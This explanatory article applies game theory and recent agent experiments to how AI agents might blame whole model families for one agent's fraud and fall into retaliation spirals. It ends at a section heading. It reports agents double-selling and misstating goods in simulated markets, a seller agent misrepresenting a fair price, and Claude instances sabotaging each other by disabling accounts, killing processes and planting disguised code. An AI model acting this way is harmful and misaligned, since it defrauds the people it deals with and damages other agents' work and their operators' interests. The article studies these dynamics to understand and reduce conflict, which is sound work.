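# Group-level attribution and retaliation spirals among interacting AI agents

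## What are group-level attribution and a retaliation spiral among AI agents?

An AI agent is a program, usually with a large language model at its core, that acts on somebody's behalf, for example by sending messages, spending money or editing files. Group-level attribution means treating one agent's act as information about the other members of its group, or blaming them for it. In a retaliation spiral, each side's retaliation provokes more from the other. If the two combine, one bad deal between two agents could end with all agents of one kind working against all agents of another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's February 2025 report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, lists conflict as one of the three main ways in which systems of many agents can fail. It also warns of feedback loops between agents that adapt to one another, but says that most of the dynamics it describes had not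 yet emerged.

A hypothetical phone repair shop uses a purchasing agent that runs on a Claude model. The agent finds a used phone on an online marketplace, haggles with the seller's agent, which runs on a GPT model, and pays $200. The phone never arrives, because the seller's agent had also promised it to someone else for $210. The next morning, a second seller offers a similar phone at the same price. This seller has a different owner and account, and the shop has never dealt with it, but its agent runs on the same GPT model. The purchasing agent can buy, ask for more proof, or refuse.

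The first half of this story already happens in simulation. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran a simulated marketplace of 100 trading agents for 30 simulated days, then put 20 of them under the control of the model being tested. Under ordinary instructions, all five tested models tried to promise one item to several buyers. Some of this may be carelessness, since the simulated platform does not reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, but a buyer who has lost $200 cannot easily tell carelessness from fraud. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents acting for 69 employees made 186 deals for real goods, worth just over $4,000 in total, and no human stepped in once the bargaining had begun.

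### Which group does the offender belong to?

An agent instance is one running copy of a model with its own instructions, memory and tools. A model family is the set of models from one developer that share a name and lineage, such as Claude, GPT or Qwen. The provider is the company that develops or serves a model and can change, restrict or withdraw its agents. An agent type is a class of agents that do the same job, such as seller agents or coding assistants, whatever model they run on. Each instance also has an operator, the person or firm that wrote its instructions.

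The repair shop could blame any of these for its loss. It has reason to suspect the second seller if it blames the GPT family, the provider or seller agents in general, but not if it blames only the one instance or its operator. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that every instance carry an identifier with a history of past incidents. This involves the same choice, since the history could cover the one instance, everything its user has run, one dated version of a system, or all versions of it.

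Which of these makes sense depends on what caused the cheating, and the evidence is mixed. When Wang and colleagues told the tested agents to exploit other traders, the share of their sales that went through with a missing item or an overstated condition rose from 15.4 to 33.4 per cent, and for GPT-5.4 it reached 55.5 per cent. Only the instructions had changed, so much of the blame would belong to the operator, although no operator had asked for the cheating in the original 15.4 per cent. In Project Deal, instructions mattered less than the model did. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on its prices once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices of aggressive sellers, while sellers on the larger Claude model got $2.68 more for the same item than sellers on the smaller one. The two results need not conflict, since hard bargaining is not cheating.

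There is no settled view of where one AI ends and another begins. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a Claude agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. The FBI arrives because the connection has been running through a defence contractor's network. They ask whether the Claudes are one agent or eighteen. The answer matters to lawyers because penalising the wrong AI does not deter the one that did the harm. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a philosophical paper, lists six ways of drawing the boundary: by weights (the numbers a model learns in training), instance, collective, lineage, character, or the whole system of model and surrounding software.

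The purchasing agent may not be able to choose among these, because it may not know who it is dealing with. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report in *AI Identity* that only 21.9 per cent of organisations give their agents their own identities. The rest use shared access keys or credentials borrowed from human staff. The shop might see only a model name, and Chan and colleagues point out that an attacker can enter a false one.

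Agents on opposite sides of a deal can also belong to the same model family. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) describes a seller's agent that could have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice but presented $1.95 to the buyer's agent as a fair price. Both agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a buyer's agent that blamed the whole family would also be blaming itself.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to study interactions like these. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Their scores are as follows, with player A's first in each cell.

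| | Player B cooperates | Player B defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in the computer tournaments he ran around 1980. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) and *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) used the same payoffs in similar tournaments with language models as players.

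Say the shop is player A, which cooperates by paying and defects by finding a way not to pay. If the seller ships the phone, the shop gets 3 points by paying and 5 by not paying. If the seller ships nothing, the shop gets 0 by paying and 1 by not paying. Defecting is better for the shop in both cases, and for the seller too, so two players who reason correctly get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Taking turns cheating each other would average 2.5 points each, which is still less than 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) shows that barter has the same structure. If Bill and Rose each prefer the other's cap, each does best by keeping their own and receiving the other's as well. Any market has to solve this problem or avoid it.

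Repeating the game is one way of overcoming it. Suppose the players meet repeatedly, with some chance after each round that the game ends, and one of them never cooperates again once the other has defected. The mathematician John Nash described this strategy, now called grim trigger, in the early 1950s. A player who defects against it gains 2 points once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). Defecting therefore raises the player's expected score only if the average number of further rounds is below one, which means that the chance of the game continuing after each round is below one half. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments in which each match had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after every round. By this calculation, defecting against grim trigger would raise a player's expected score only at 75 per cent. Milder strategies exist, above all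 tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move.

All of this assumes that a player can tell when it is meeting the same opponent again. Group-level attribution turns many short games with strangers into one long game with a group. If the shop treats the whole GPT family as its opponent, it meets the second seller as a player that cheated in the first round, whereas it would start a new game if it treated each instance as a separate opponent.

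Outside the laboratory, cooperating can mean honouring a deal, sharing a resource, or leaving another agent's work alone. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that failed to share a resource. They were managing jobs on a system of limited capacity and flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 of the 2.4 million jobs submitted. Refusing to trade is slightly different from defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the game in which players can also stay out, which is worth more than mutual defection and less than mutual cooperation. With that option, defecting is no longer the best response to every move. An agent that walks away from a suspicious seller may be staying out rather than defecting.

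Group-level attribution can harm an honest seller, who loses a sale because of somebody else's fraud. Weisel (2015), in *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict*, separates two ways of showing hostility to another group: harming it and denying it help. The lost sale is an example of the second, milder way if the buyer refused out of hostility.

### Retaliation, favouritism and revenge

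Hugh-Jones, Ron and Zultan (2018), in *Humans reciprocate by discriminating against group peers*, designed an experiment with people to separate several motives by varying the recipients. They sorted 192 participants into small teams and paired each participant with someone from another team for a game in which the partner could return money or keep it. Each participant then divided 70 tokens between two other people. One was the earlier partner, a teammate of that partner, or one of the participant's own teammates. The other always came from an uninvolved team.

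Suppose the original seller comes back to the repair shop with another phone and the purchasing agent refuses it. This is direct reciprocity, which means returning help or harm to the individual who gave it.

If the agent refuses the second seller, which has done nothing, because of what the first one did, it is practising group reciprocity. This means returning one individual's help or harm to other members of that individual's group. A refusal alone does not prove this, because an agent that has just lost $200 may be equally wary of every seller for a while, including one running on a Gemini model. The agent is responding to the group only if it treats GPT sellers worse than sellers from a model family that was not involved. To allow this comparison, Hugh-Jones and colleagues always included someone from a neutral team.

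Even without fraud, a purchasing agent running on Claude might choose a Claude seller over a GPT seller offering the same phone at the same price. This would be in-group favouritism, which means giving more to members of one's own group than to others. It needs no grievance and can exist without hostility to the group that gets less. Project Deal offered a hint of it when a Claude agent selling nineteen ping-pong balls expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude", although a friendly remark is much weaker evidence than a measured preference.

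In a final variation, another shop's Claude agent loses the $200 to fraud. The repair shop's agent hears about it and refuses the second GPT seller, though neither of them had any part in the original sale. Social psychologists call this vicarious retribution, meaning retaliation by someone who was not the victim, often against someone who was not the offender. The paper *Vicarious Retribution* introduced the idea to explain one kind of aggression between human groups.

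In each of these cases the seller sees only a lost sale and cannot tell whether the buyer holds a grudge or has merely concluded that GPT sellers are a bad risk. Group-level attribution covers both, and the seller may mistake a judgment about risk for a grudge.

### The four links of a spiral

One refused sale is not a feud. For the shop's loss to grow into a conflict between Claude agents and GPT agents, four things have to happen:

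1. An agent retaliates against the agent that wronged it.
2. It extends the retaliation to members of the offender's group who had no part in the offence.
3. Agents on the other side do the same in return.
4. Each round provokes at least as much harm as the last.

Each link needs its own evidence. The clearest evidence for the first comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had three instances of the same Claude model rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The instances soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed each other's processes, and planted code disguised as a rival's. This was fierce retaliation, but it was aimed at actual rivals. The experiment has no bearing on the second link because there were no bystanders to punish and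 all three agents belonged to the same family.

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested whether blame spreads to bystanders. Agents with arbitrary group labels divided points for ten rounds, and then a member of an agent's own group was exposed as a cheat. On 14 of 15 OpenAI models, the cheat afterwards received none of the 10 points on offer. The agents hardly penalized the rest of the group, and on 14 of the 15 models their preference for its uninvolved members changed by less than one point. But the cheat belonged to the agent's own group, and agents might be less forgiving towards outsiders. Chen also found that agents applied what they had seen a group do over many rounds to strangers with the same label. One dishonest GPT seller might therefore not harm the next one's reputation, although a long run of them would.

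The third link needs memory and some notion of a side. The rejected seller has to notice that a Claude agent turned it down, record this or pass it on, and then treat other Claude agents worse. Many agents would forget the rejection because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, they keep no memory between sessions by default. Markets can provide that memory, as in the simulated market of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), where agents keep a lasting memory of past trades and buyers also see each seller's reputation. Even so, two GPT sellers with different owners are competitors, and it is not obvious why either would retaliate on the other's behalf.

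The fourth link depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of further defections that one defection provokes in the next round. It has to be at least one for a quarrel to keep going. If ten refusals provoke five, and those five provoke two or three, the quarrel dies out. Anthropic's three-way fight, which had no groups, shows how much this can vary between models. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or did not end within the four hours allowed. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, in some cases after one agent had won by force and then given back what it took.

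## How can one defection grow into a lasting feud?

Two agents that would both rather cooperate, and that never set out to cheat, can end up in a long feud after one mistake if each strictly returns like for like. Say the repair shop's purchasing agent now buys one phone a week from the same seller's agent. Both play tit-for-tat and begin by cooperating. For months every phone arrives and every payment clears. Then the seller's agent mistypes an address and the shop gets nothing.

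The next week the shop's agent finds a way not to pay. The seller's agent ships as usual, because the shop paid the week before. A week later the seller's agent copies the missed payment and ships nothing, while the shop's agent copies the delivery and pays. From then on they take turns cheating, and each averages 2.5 points a week instead of 3. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, call this a vendetta. Each defection provokes exactly one more, a multiplication factor of one, so the quarrel neither grows nor dies out.

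A second mistake can end the vendetta or deepen it. If the agent whose turn it is to cheat cooperates by accident, both have cooperated in the same week and the peace returns. If the agent whose turn it is to cooperate slips instead, both have defected, and they carry on defecting until another slip sets them taking turns again. Suppose that slips in either direction are equally likely. From peace or from mutual defection, the next slip always leads to taking turns. From taking turns, it leads to peace or to mutual defection with equal chance. Over a long time the pair therefore spends a quarter of its weeks at peace, half taking turns and a quarter in mutual defection. Each agent cooperates half the time and earns

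¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25 points per round.

Nowak and Sigmund (2007) point out in *How Populations Cohere* that two players who toss a coin before every move would do just as well.

Making mistakes rarer only delays the feud. Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that the performance of tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low error rates. If each agent slips once in 100 moves, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, and if each slips once in 10,000 moves, it comes after about 5,000. The long-run average payoff is 2.25 either way, although two agents that trade only a few dozen times may stop before either makes a mistake.

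For a market, 2.25 may be too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that an agent that means to cheat sometimes cooperates by accident. Parcels get lost, but a seller who means to keep the goods rarely ships them by mistake. If errors only turn cooperation into defection, two tit-for-tat players eventually reach mutual defection and stay there, with 1 point each. Two players of grim trigger, which never forgives, get there almost as soon as the first parcel is lost.

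### Generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift

The simplest remedy is to leave some defections unanswered. A player using generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other side cooperates, and cooperates with probability g, its generosity, after the other side defects. Each defection then provokes only 1 − g further defections on average, so the multiplication factor falls below one. With g at one third, a single mistake leads to an average of two more defections before retaliation stops. If each player slips once in 100 moves, two such players still cooperate about 97 per cent of the time.

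Too much generosity makes cheating worthwhile. In the standard notation, T is the temptation payoff for cheating a cooperator (5), R the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S the sucker's payoff (0). The largest safe generosity is

min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

The formula keeps g low enough that two kinds of opponent gain nothing by cheating. The first cheats once, gaining T − R, or 2 points, and then cooperates. In the next round, the generous player defects with probability 1 − g, which gives the opponent 0 points instead of 3. The opponent gains nothing overall if 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be at most 1/3. The second kind cheats every time. It gets 5 points when the generous player forgives it and 1 point otherwise, which averages less than 3 if g is less than 1/2. The stricter limit applies, so the formula gives 1/3, the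 value that Boerlijst and colleagues also use for these payoffs.

A constant defector facing generosity of one third averages ⅓ × 5 + ⅔ × 1 = 2.33 points per round. It would get 3 by cooperating, so it has no reason to cheat. The generous player still does worse against a constant defector than a strict tit-for-tat player would. It averages 0.67 points per round, while the strict player would get 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the others.

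Generosity also helps people cooperate despite errors. In experiments by Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, reported in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, an action sometimes had a different effect from the one the player intended. These errors reduced cooperation when the partner played strict tit-for-tat, but a more generous partner largely offset the damage.

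Generous tit-for-tat may not last. Nowak and Sigmund simulated populations in which successful strategies spread and new ones kept appearing at random. Constant defectors took over first, then a small cluster of tit-for-tat players displaced them, and generous tit-for-tat soon replaced those. But when everyone is generous, players rarely need to retaliate, and players that always cooperate spread by chance. Constant defectors then exploited them, and the cycle began again.

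Contrite tit-for-tat handles mistakes differently, by giving each player a good or bad standing. A player loses good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. A player in good standing keeps it when defecting against someone in bad standing. The contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and the other player is not. After defecting by accident, it therefore accepts one round of punishment without retaliating.

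Win-stay, lose-shift players ignore standing. They repeat their last move if it earned 5 or 3 points and switch if it earned 1 or 0. The table shows what happens when player A defects by mistake in round 2. C stands for cooperation and D for defection, with A's move listed first.

| Round | Tit-for-tat | Contrite tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| 2 | D, C | D, C | D, C |
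| 3 | C, D | C, D | D, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C | C, C |

Both remedies restore cooperation by round 4. Compared with unbroken cooperation, the two players together lose 2 points under contrition and 5 under win-stay, lose-shift. Boerlijst and colleagues also let strategies compete in 100 simulated populations that began with only constant defectors. With the temptation payoff raised to 5.5, contrite tit-for-tat or close variants of it took over in 79 of them.

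Those simulations contained only errors of execution, in which a player does the wrong thing and both sides can see it. Contrition fails when a player misreads what the other did. Suppose the phone arrives but the shop's software logs it as missing. The shop's agent refuses the next payment. The seller's agent knows it shipped the phone, so it sees the refusal as an unprovoked offence and ships nothing the following week. The shop's agent sees this as a second fraud. Each believes it is in the right, and the two take turns punishing each other as in the original vendetta.

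Win-stay, lose-shift also survives this kind of error, because it does not depend on who was to blame. Its weakness is that it cooperates with a constant defector every second round, so the defector alternates between 5 points and 1 and averages 3, exactly what it would have earned by cooperating. Boerlijst and colleagues found that for this reason the strategy stops being evolutionarily stable once the temptation payoff reaches 5, meaning that some rare newcomer can then displace it.

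The best remedy therefore depends on the other players' strategies. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* compared all three remedies in tournaments and simulations. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players that had not adapted to errors, and contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring cooperation among players that had. The order of moves also matters. In a sale, for example, one side often pays before the other ships. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* reports that when players take turns, can make mistakes and remember only the last round, stable cooperation requires them to cooperate with a certain probability after mutual defection. None of the strategies that do this is evolutionarily stable, so cooperation tends to be somewhat lower than when players move simultaneously.

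All of the remedies are simple enough to write into an agent's instructions. The experiments described later test what language models do without such instructions.

### When the opponent is a group

In all these games, each player knows which opponent it is facing. Stewart and Raihani (2022), in *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, drop this assumption. In their model, people remember the members of a small social circle as individuals and judge everybody else by the average behaviour of their group. A purchasing agent that can see only which model a seller runs on would be in much the same position. The probability that a player cooperates with a member of a group is

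p = s(k/n) + r.

- n is the number of group members that the player deals with. The whole group may be much larger.
- k is the number of those n members that cooperated with the player in the last round.
- r is the probability of cooperating even if none of them did. It is the group version of generosity.
- s measures how strongly the player reacts. It is the amount by which p rises as the share of cooperators goes from none to all.

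If n and s are both 1 and r is 0, this is ordinary tit-for-tat. A player with s = 0.8 and r = 0.2 that deals with ten members of a group is certain to cooperate if all ten cooperated last time. If nine did, it cooperates with each of the ten with probability 0.92, including the one that defected. If none did, the probability is 0.2.

Stewart and Raihani let players copy the strategies of others who earn more, mostly within their own group, and asked when cooperation survives. In their game a player can pay a cost C to give another a benefit B. Stable cooperation requires s + r = 1, so that players answer full cooperation with full cooperation. It also requires r to stay below a limit, ρ. With a single partner the limit is 1 − C/B, which is also the largest safe generosity in this game. For large n it is roughly

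ρ ≈ ½ (Gα/n²)(B/C − 1),

where G is the number of groups and α is the rate at which players copy members of other groups. If nothing else changes, doubling n cuts the room for forgiveness to about a quarter.

Cooperation becomes fragile because the punishment for one member's cheating is spread across the whole group. The cheat avoids the whole burden of helping but bears only a small part of the outsider's distrust, which falls on all n members. This deters little unless the group polices its own members, and the honest members lose cooperation they had earned. A player can make up for the weak deterrent only by reacting more sharply, so the cooperative strategies that survive in large groups are the least forgiving ones, which also keep a quarrel going longest.

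Stewart and Raihani call a stereotype negative if a player is more likely to defect against members of the group than to cooperate with them. When the benefit of cooperating was 20 times what the player gave up, stereotypes became negative once players dealt with more than about 50 members of each group. When the benefit was five times as large, about ten members were enough. A busy purchasing agent could easily deal with more than 50 sellers that run on the same model family.

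These thresholds are long-run averages, not descriptions of a single feud. They cover populations that swing between periods of cooperation and defection, and they depend on how people copy one another. Stewart and Raihani also found that stereotypes can stay positive in easier conditions, but that some positive stereotypes turned negative when the benefit of cooperating suddenly fell from five times what the cooperator gave up to two and a half times. When remembering individuals takes very little effort, they found that it is best not to stereotype at all. Software can easily store a record of every trading partner, provided that the agent can tell its partners apart.

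Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable view of stereotyping in *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity*. They studied a population in which people help others according to reputation, and let rare newcomers sometimes judge someone by the population's general reputation instead of that person's own. Without stereotyping, 25 combinations of a social norm and a cooperative strategy were stable. There were 44 when newcomers stereotyped a fifth of the time and 60 when they always did, and the original 25 remained stable in both cases. This suggests that stereotyping can support trust among strangers, but it has little bearing on feuds because only the newcomers stereotype and there is no second group to retaliate.

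### How many agents answer one offence?

Stewart and Raihani's rule can also show how far one offence spreads, although they do not use it this way. In a hypothetical example, ten Claude buyers trade with ten GPT sellers, and every buyer deals with every seller in each round. All twenty agents follow the rule with s = 0.8 and r = 0.2, and all cooperate until one seller cheats one buyer.

Suppose first that each buyer goes only by its own experience. The victim has seen nine of ten sellers cooperate, so it now defects against each of the ten with probability 0.08. That makes 0.8 expected defections in the next round. The other nine buyers have seen nothing and carry on as before. Any seller that the victim defects against reacts in the same way towards the ten buyers, with another 0.8 expected defections. The multiplication factor is 0.8, and the whole chain, including the original offence,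 comes to

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 defections.

The quarrel dies out, but because the victim distrusts all ten sellers equally, nine tenths of its retaliation hits sellers that did nothing wrong.

Two agents playing generous tit-for-tat with g = 0.2 would also have a factor of 0.8 and a chain of five. When one victim blames the whole group, bystanders suffer unfairly, but the expected length of the quarrel doesn't change, so a quarrel that would have died out still does.

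This changes if other buyers join in. Suppose all ten share a memory, and the victim writes in it that a GPT seller took the money and sent nothing. If the note doesn't make clear that this happened once, to one buyer, each of the ten may count it as its own loss. If all do, each defects against each seller with probability 0.08, so the expected number of defections across the 100 pairs of buyer and seller is 8. Only one of those pairs consists of the victim and the cheat, and in 81 of them neither agent was involved in the original fraud.

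The buyers could also share their records and average them. Together they had 100 dealings in the last round and one went wrong, so each buyer defects against each seller with probability 0.008. Over 100 pairs, the expected number of defections is again 0.8.

| How the buyers record the offence | Buyers that react | Probability of defecting against each seller | Multiplication factor |
|---|---|---|---|
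| Only the victim counts it | 1 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| All ten count it as their own loss | 10 | 0.08 | 8 |
| All ten pool their records and average them | 10 | 0.008 | 0.8 |

The factor is s multiplied by the number of agents that count the offence in full. With s = 0.8, just two such agents push it above one, to 1.6. Forgiveness alone is a poor remedy, and counting each offence only once is safer. To bring the factor for ten agents below one, s would have to be below 0.1, and each agent would then cooperate more than 90 per cent of the time even with a group whose members had all cheated it.

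In their supplement, Stewart and Raihani report a similar result for averaging. When members of a group pool what they have seen of another group, the conditions for stable cooperation do not change. But cooperation becomes markedly more fragile when the whole population outside the judged group draws on one common record. So even careful averaging may do harm if it pools observations too widely.

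All three factors hold only while defections are rare. If every offence provoked eight more, there would be 64 after two rounds and 512 after three, but 100 pairs cannot produce 512 defections in a round. Growth slows once most agents have counted most of the other side as cheats. By then the two groups are in open conflict and the original $200 hardly matters, though each agent still cooperates a fifth of the time because r is 0.2.

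The example also assumes that both sides behave alike. If the buyers all count the offence in full but each seller responds only to its own experience, the factor alternates between 8 and 0.8, so the number of defections still grows 6.4-fold every two rounds. If the sellers do not retaliate, the conflict ends after the buyers' first reaction.

### Misread signals and mistaken beliefs

A tit-for-tat player reacts to what the other side did, whatever the reason for it, but many accounts of war put more weight on what each side believes about the other. The best known is the spiral model, which the political scientist Robert Jervis set out in 1976. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's (2014) summary of this line of thought in *Cycles of Conflict*, group B sees group A do something that looks aggressive, concludes that A is probably aggressive, and acts aggressively itself. Unless A fully understands that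 B is only responding, it takes the response as evidence that B is aggressive, so each side's precautions confirm the other's fears.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky noticed that this explains how conflicts start but not why most of them stop. In their own model, two groups take turns acting, each time through a new member. That member sees only whether the other group's last act looked friendly or hostile, responds to it, and then decides how to act toward the other group's next member. With probability π, a friendly act looks hostile. Each group consists either entirely of normal members or entirely of aggressive ones, and everyone starts out assigning a small probability, μ₀, to the other group being aggressive. A normal member wants to be friendly to a friendly group and hostile to a hostile one.

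Take μ₀ = 10 per cent and π = 5 per cent (these are not figures from the paper). If the first act looks hostile, the other group may be aggressive, or it may be normal and misunderstood. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, puts the probability that it is aggressive at

0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 69 per cent.

The observer misreads a friendly act by a member of the first group as hostile and responds with hostility. The next member of the first group sees this hostile response but does not know about the misreading, so it retaliates, and two peaceful groups are now in conflict.

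A later member knows that something could have gone wrong at any earlier point. With t chances for a misreading, the probability that the other group is aggressive, given a hostile signal, is

μₜ = μ₀/(μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)(1 − (1 − π)ᵗ)).

The probability that a hostile group has bad intent falls from 69 per cent at the first step to 53 at the second and 29.5 at the sixth. Hostility becomes weaker evidence of bad intent over time because there has been more time for an accident to cause it. Suppose that mutual friendliness is worth 3 points, mutual hostility 2 and friendliness towards a hostile group 0. A member then risks a friendly approach once the probability falls below 29.8 per cent, which happens at the sixth step. If the other group is normal and reads the approach correctly, the conflict ends. The sequence then starts again, and a new misreading can set off another conflict.

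Each member in this model acts only to protect itself from a group it believes is dangerous, not to get revenge. One bad member can also have the same effect as a misreading. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that the mathematics stays the same if a fraction π of an otherwise normal group always acts aggressively. A few dishonest GPT sellers could therefore set two mostly honest groups against each other. However, the model is built on the assumption that everyone judges the whole group by one member's act, so it cannot show whether AI agents would do so.

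Fewer misunderstandings do not necessarily mean less conflict. If π, the chance of a misunderstanding, falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent in the example, a hostile act becomes much stronger evidence of bad intent, and the friendly approach comes at the 26th step instead of the sixth. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that as π approaches zero, conflicts between normal groups become rarer but longer, and the average loss approaches zero only if the initial suspicion does too.

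The conflict persists because nobody knows how it began. A group that learned its own misread act had started it would realise that the other side's hostility was not evidence of bad intent, and would make peace at once. Remembering a little more does not have this effect. When Acemoglu and Wolitzky let members see any fixed number of past signals, and also let them remember old grievances, conflicts still arose and attempts at peace still recurred, though no longer at regular intervals. AI agents could in principle do better by keeping complete transaction logs. The logs would have to show what each side actually did, because a shop that consults only its own faulty record of missing parcels will go on believing that the seller cheated first.

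In the basic version of the model, each hostile act provokes one more, so the conflict persists without growing more severe. Acemoglu and Wolitzky add escalation in an extension. The peaceful ending also depends on their choice of game. Their normal members do best by being friendly to a friendly group, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each player does best by cheating a cooperator. Because each player in their model acts only once, the only equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma would be permanent defection. Market agents that never expect to meet again would therefore need some other reason to deal honestly, such as a reputation that future buyers can check.

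## When is there good reason to judge an agent by its group?

After losing $200 to a fraudulent GPT seller, the repair shop's agent might refuse to buy from the next GPT seller for two reasons. The first fraud is evidence that the next seller is more likely to cheat, and refusing may deter fraud because lost sales give somebody on the sellers' side a reason to stop it. Either reason can hold without the other. If every copy of a model cheats, the evidence against the next copy is strong, but refusing to trade with it will not reform it. A threat against a whole group can keep its members honest even if they share only a name.

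### What one copy reveals about another

Instances of one model have more in common than the members of any human group, because they run on the same weights. They can differ only in their instructions, memory, tools and surrounding software, and through chance in how the model picks its words. In an experiment Anthropic described in August 2026, 30 agents on the same model started building a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them named their branch (a separate line of work in a shared code store) "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

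In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk to one another, they also all settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. Anthropic doesn't report the number of games, so this is only an anecdote. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to differ more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models.

Even if copies of a model behave alike, the second GPT seller deserves more suspicion than a Gemini seller only if GPT agents share a fault that Gemini agents lack. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* They had each of nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading how similar it was to the other player, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, and took ten answers at each level.

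When the instructions did not mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected almost every time. Six of those eight always defected at a similarity score of 0 per cent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80 per cent, in 70 per cent of its answers, and never cooperated at higher scores. The ninth model, the older GPT-4o, mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

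A defection in the plain game is almost no evidence of a player's model family, since nearly every family defects there. At a similarity score of 90 per cent, family matters a great deal, because Gemini 3 Flash cooperates and GPT 5.4 mini does not. The two GPT models also behaved differently, so a family name can be too broad to predict behaviour even where the exact version predicts it well.

In their written reasoning, the models that cooperated treated their own payoff as important in every setting and rarely considered the joint result, so they were not acting out of loyalty to their own kind. To see how self-interest could favor cooperating, suppose an agent believes that the other player will follow it into cheating with probability b and will otherwise cooperate. With the payoffs used so far, cheating brings 1 point if the other follows and 5 if it does not, or 5 − 4b on average. Once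 b reaches one half, that is no better than the 3 points from cooperating. Many philosophers reject this argument because choosing to cooperate does not cause the other player to do so, and GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason the same way.

Agents may also be poor judges of which agents are similar. Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. Models that read another model's reasoning and rated the similarity themselves consistently rated it as high. An agent that overestimates similarity would blame too many others, although this experiment measured cooperation, not blame.

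People also tend to see the members of another group as more alike than they are, which psychologists call out-group homogeneity. They tend to attribute a stranger's actions to character even when circumstances are the cause. Copies of one model may really be almost all alike, but it is still a mistake to attribute their actions to character when circumstances are the cause. The agents in Anthropic's three-way fight over a program made this mistake, and some of their fights ended only once they recognised that their orders conflicted.

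### From one fraud to the next seller

How far suspicion should spread depends on how likely it is that the cause of the fraud is common to the group. Suppose that 5 per cent of selling agents are hostile, meaning that they always cheat, and that the rest never do. With probability c, all the agents in a family share one disposition, so that either all of them are hostile or none is. Otherwise each agent's disposition is independent of the others'. After one GPT seller has cheated, the probability that the next one is hostile is

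c + 0.05(1 − c).

If the disposition is shared, the next seller is certain to be hostile. If it is not, the fraud is no evidence about the next seller, whose risk of being hostile is still 5 per cent. The same fraud can therefore justify strong suspicion or only mild caution, depending on c, the probability that the disposition is shared. The probability that the next seller is hostile is 0.81 when c is 0.8 and 0.145 when c is 0.1.

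The inference is weaker when honest sellers sometimes fail to deliver by accident. If they fail 5 per cent of the time, 9.75 per cent of all first sales go wrong, and hostile sellers account for only about half of those. The probability that the next seller is hostile then falls to 42 per cent in one case and just under 10 per cent in the other.

| Probability that the disposition is shared (c) | Next seller hostile, after one fraud | Next seller hostile, if the failure may be an accident | Next seller hostile, after one fraud and one honest sale (no accidents) |
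|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.5% | 9.6% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 81% | 42% | 5% |

Suppose the phone costs $200 and is worth $260 to the shop. The shop gains $60 from an honest sale and loses $200 to a fraud, so buying is worthwhile if the risk of fraud is below about 23 per cent. Without accidents, this means c must be below about 0.19. If the shop thinks a shared cause is less likely than that, it should buy from the second GPT seller, even though the first has just defrauded it.

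In this example, if a second GPT seller delivers, the family cannot share a hostile disposition, so the risk from the next seller returns to 5 per cent whatever the value of c.

That is too generous if the shared fault appears only under certain conditions. The first seller cheated after someone else offered it $210. Every GPT seller might do the same when it gets a higher offer, and those that never got one would look honest. Copies that all defect at the same moment could also have clean records until then. A single seller that turned down a better offer is therefore more reassuring than many that never had one.

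### Wrong causes, false labels and missing counterexamples

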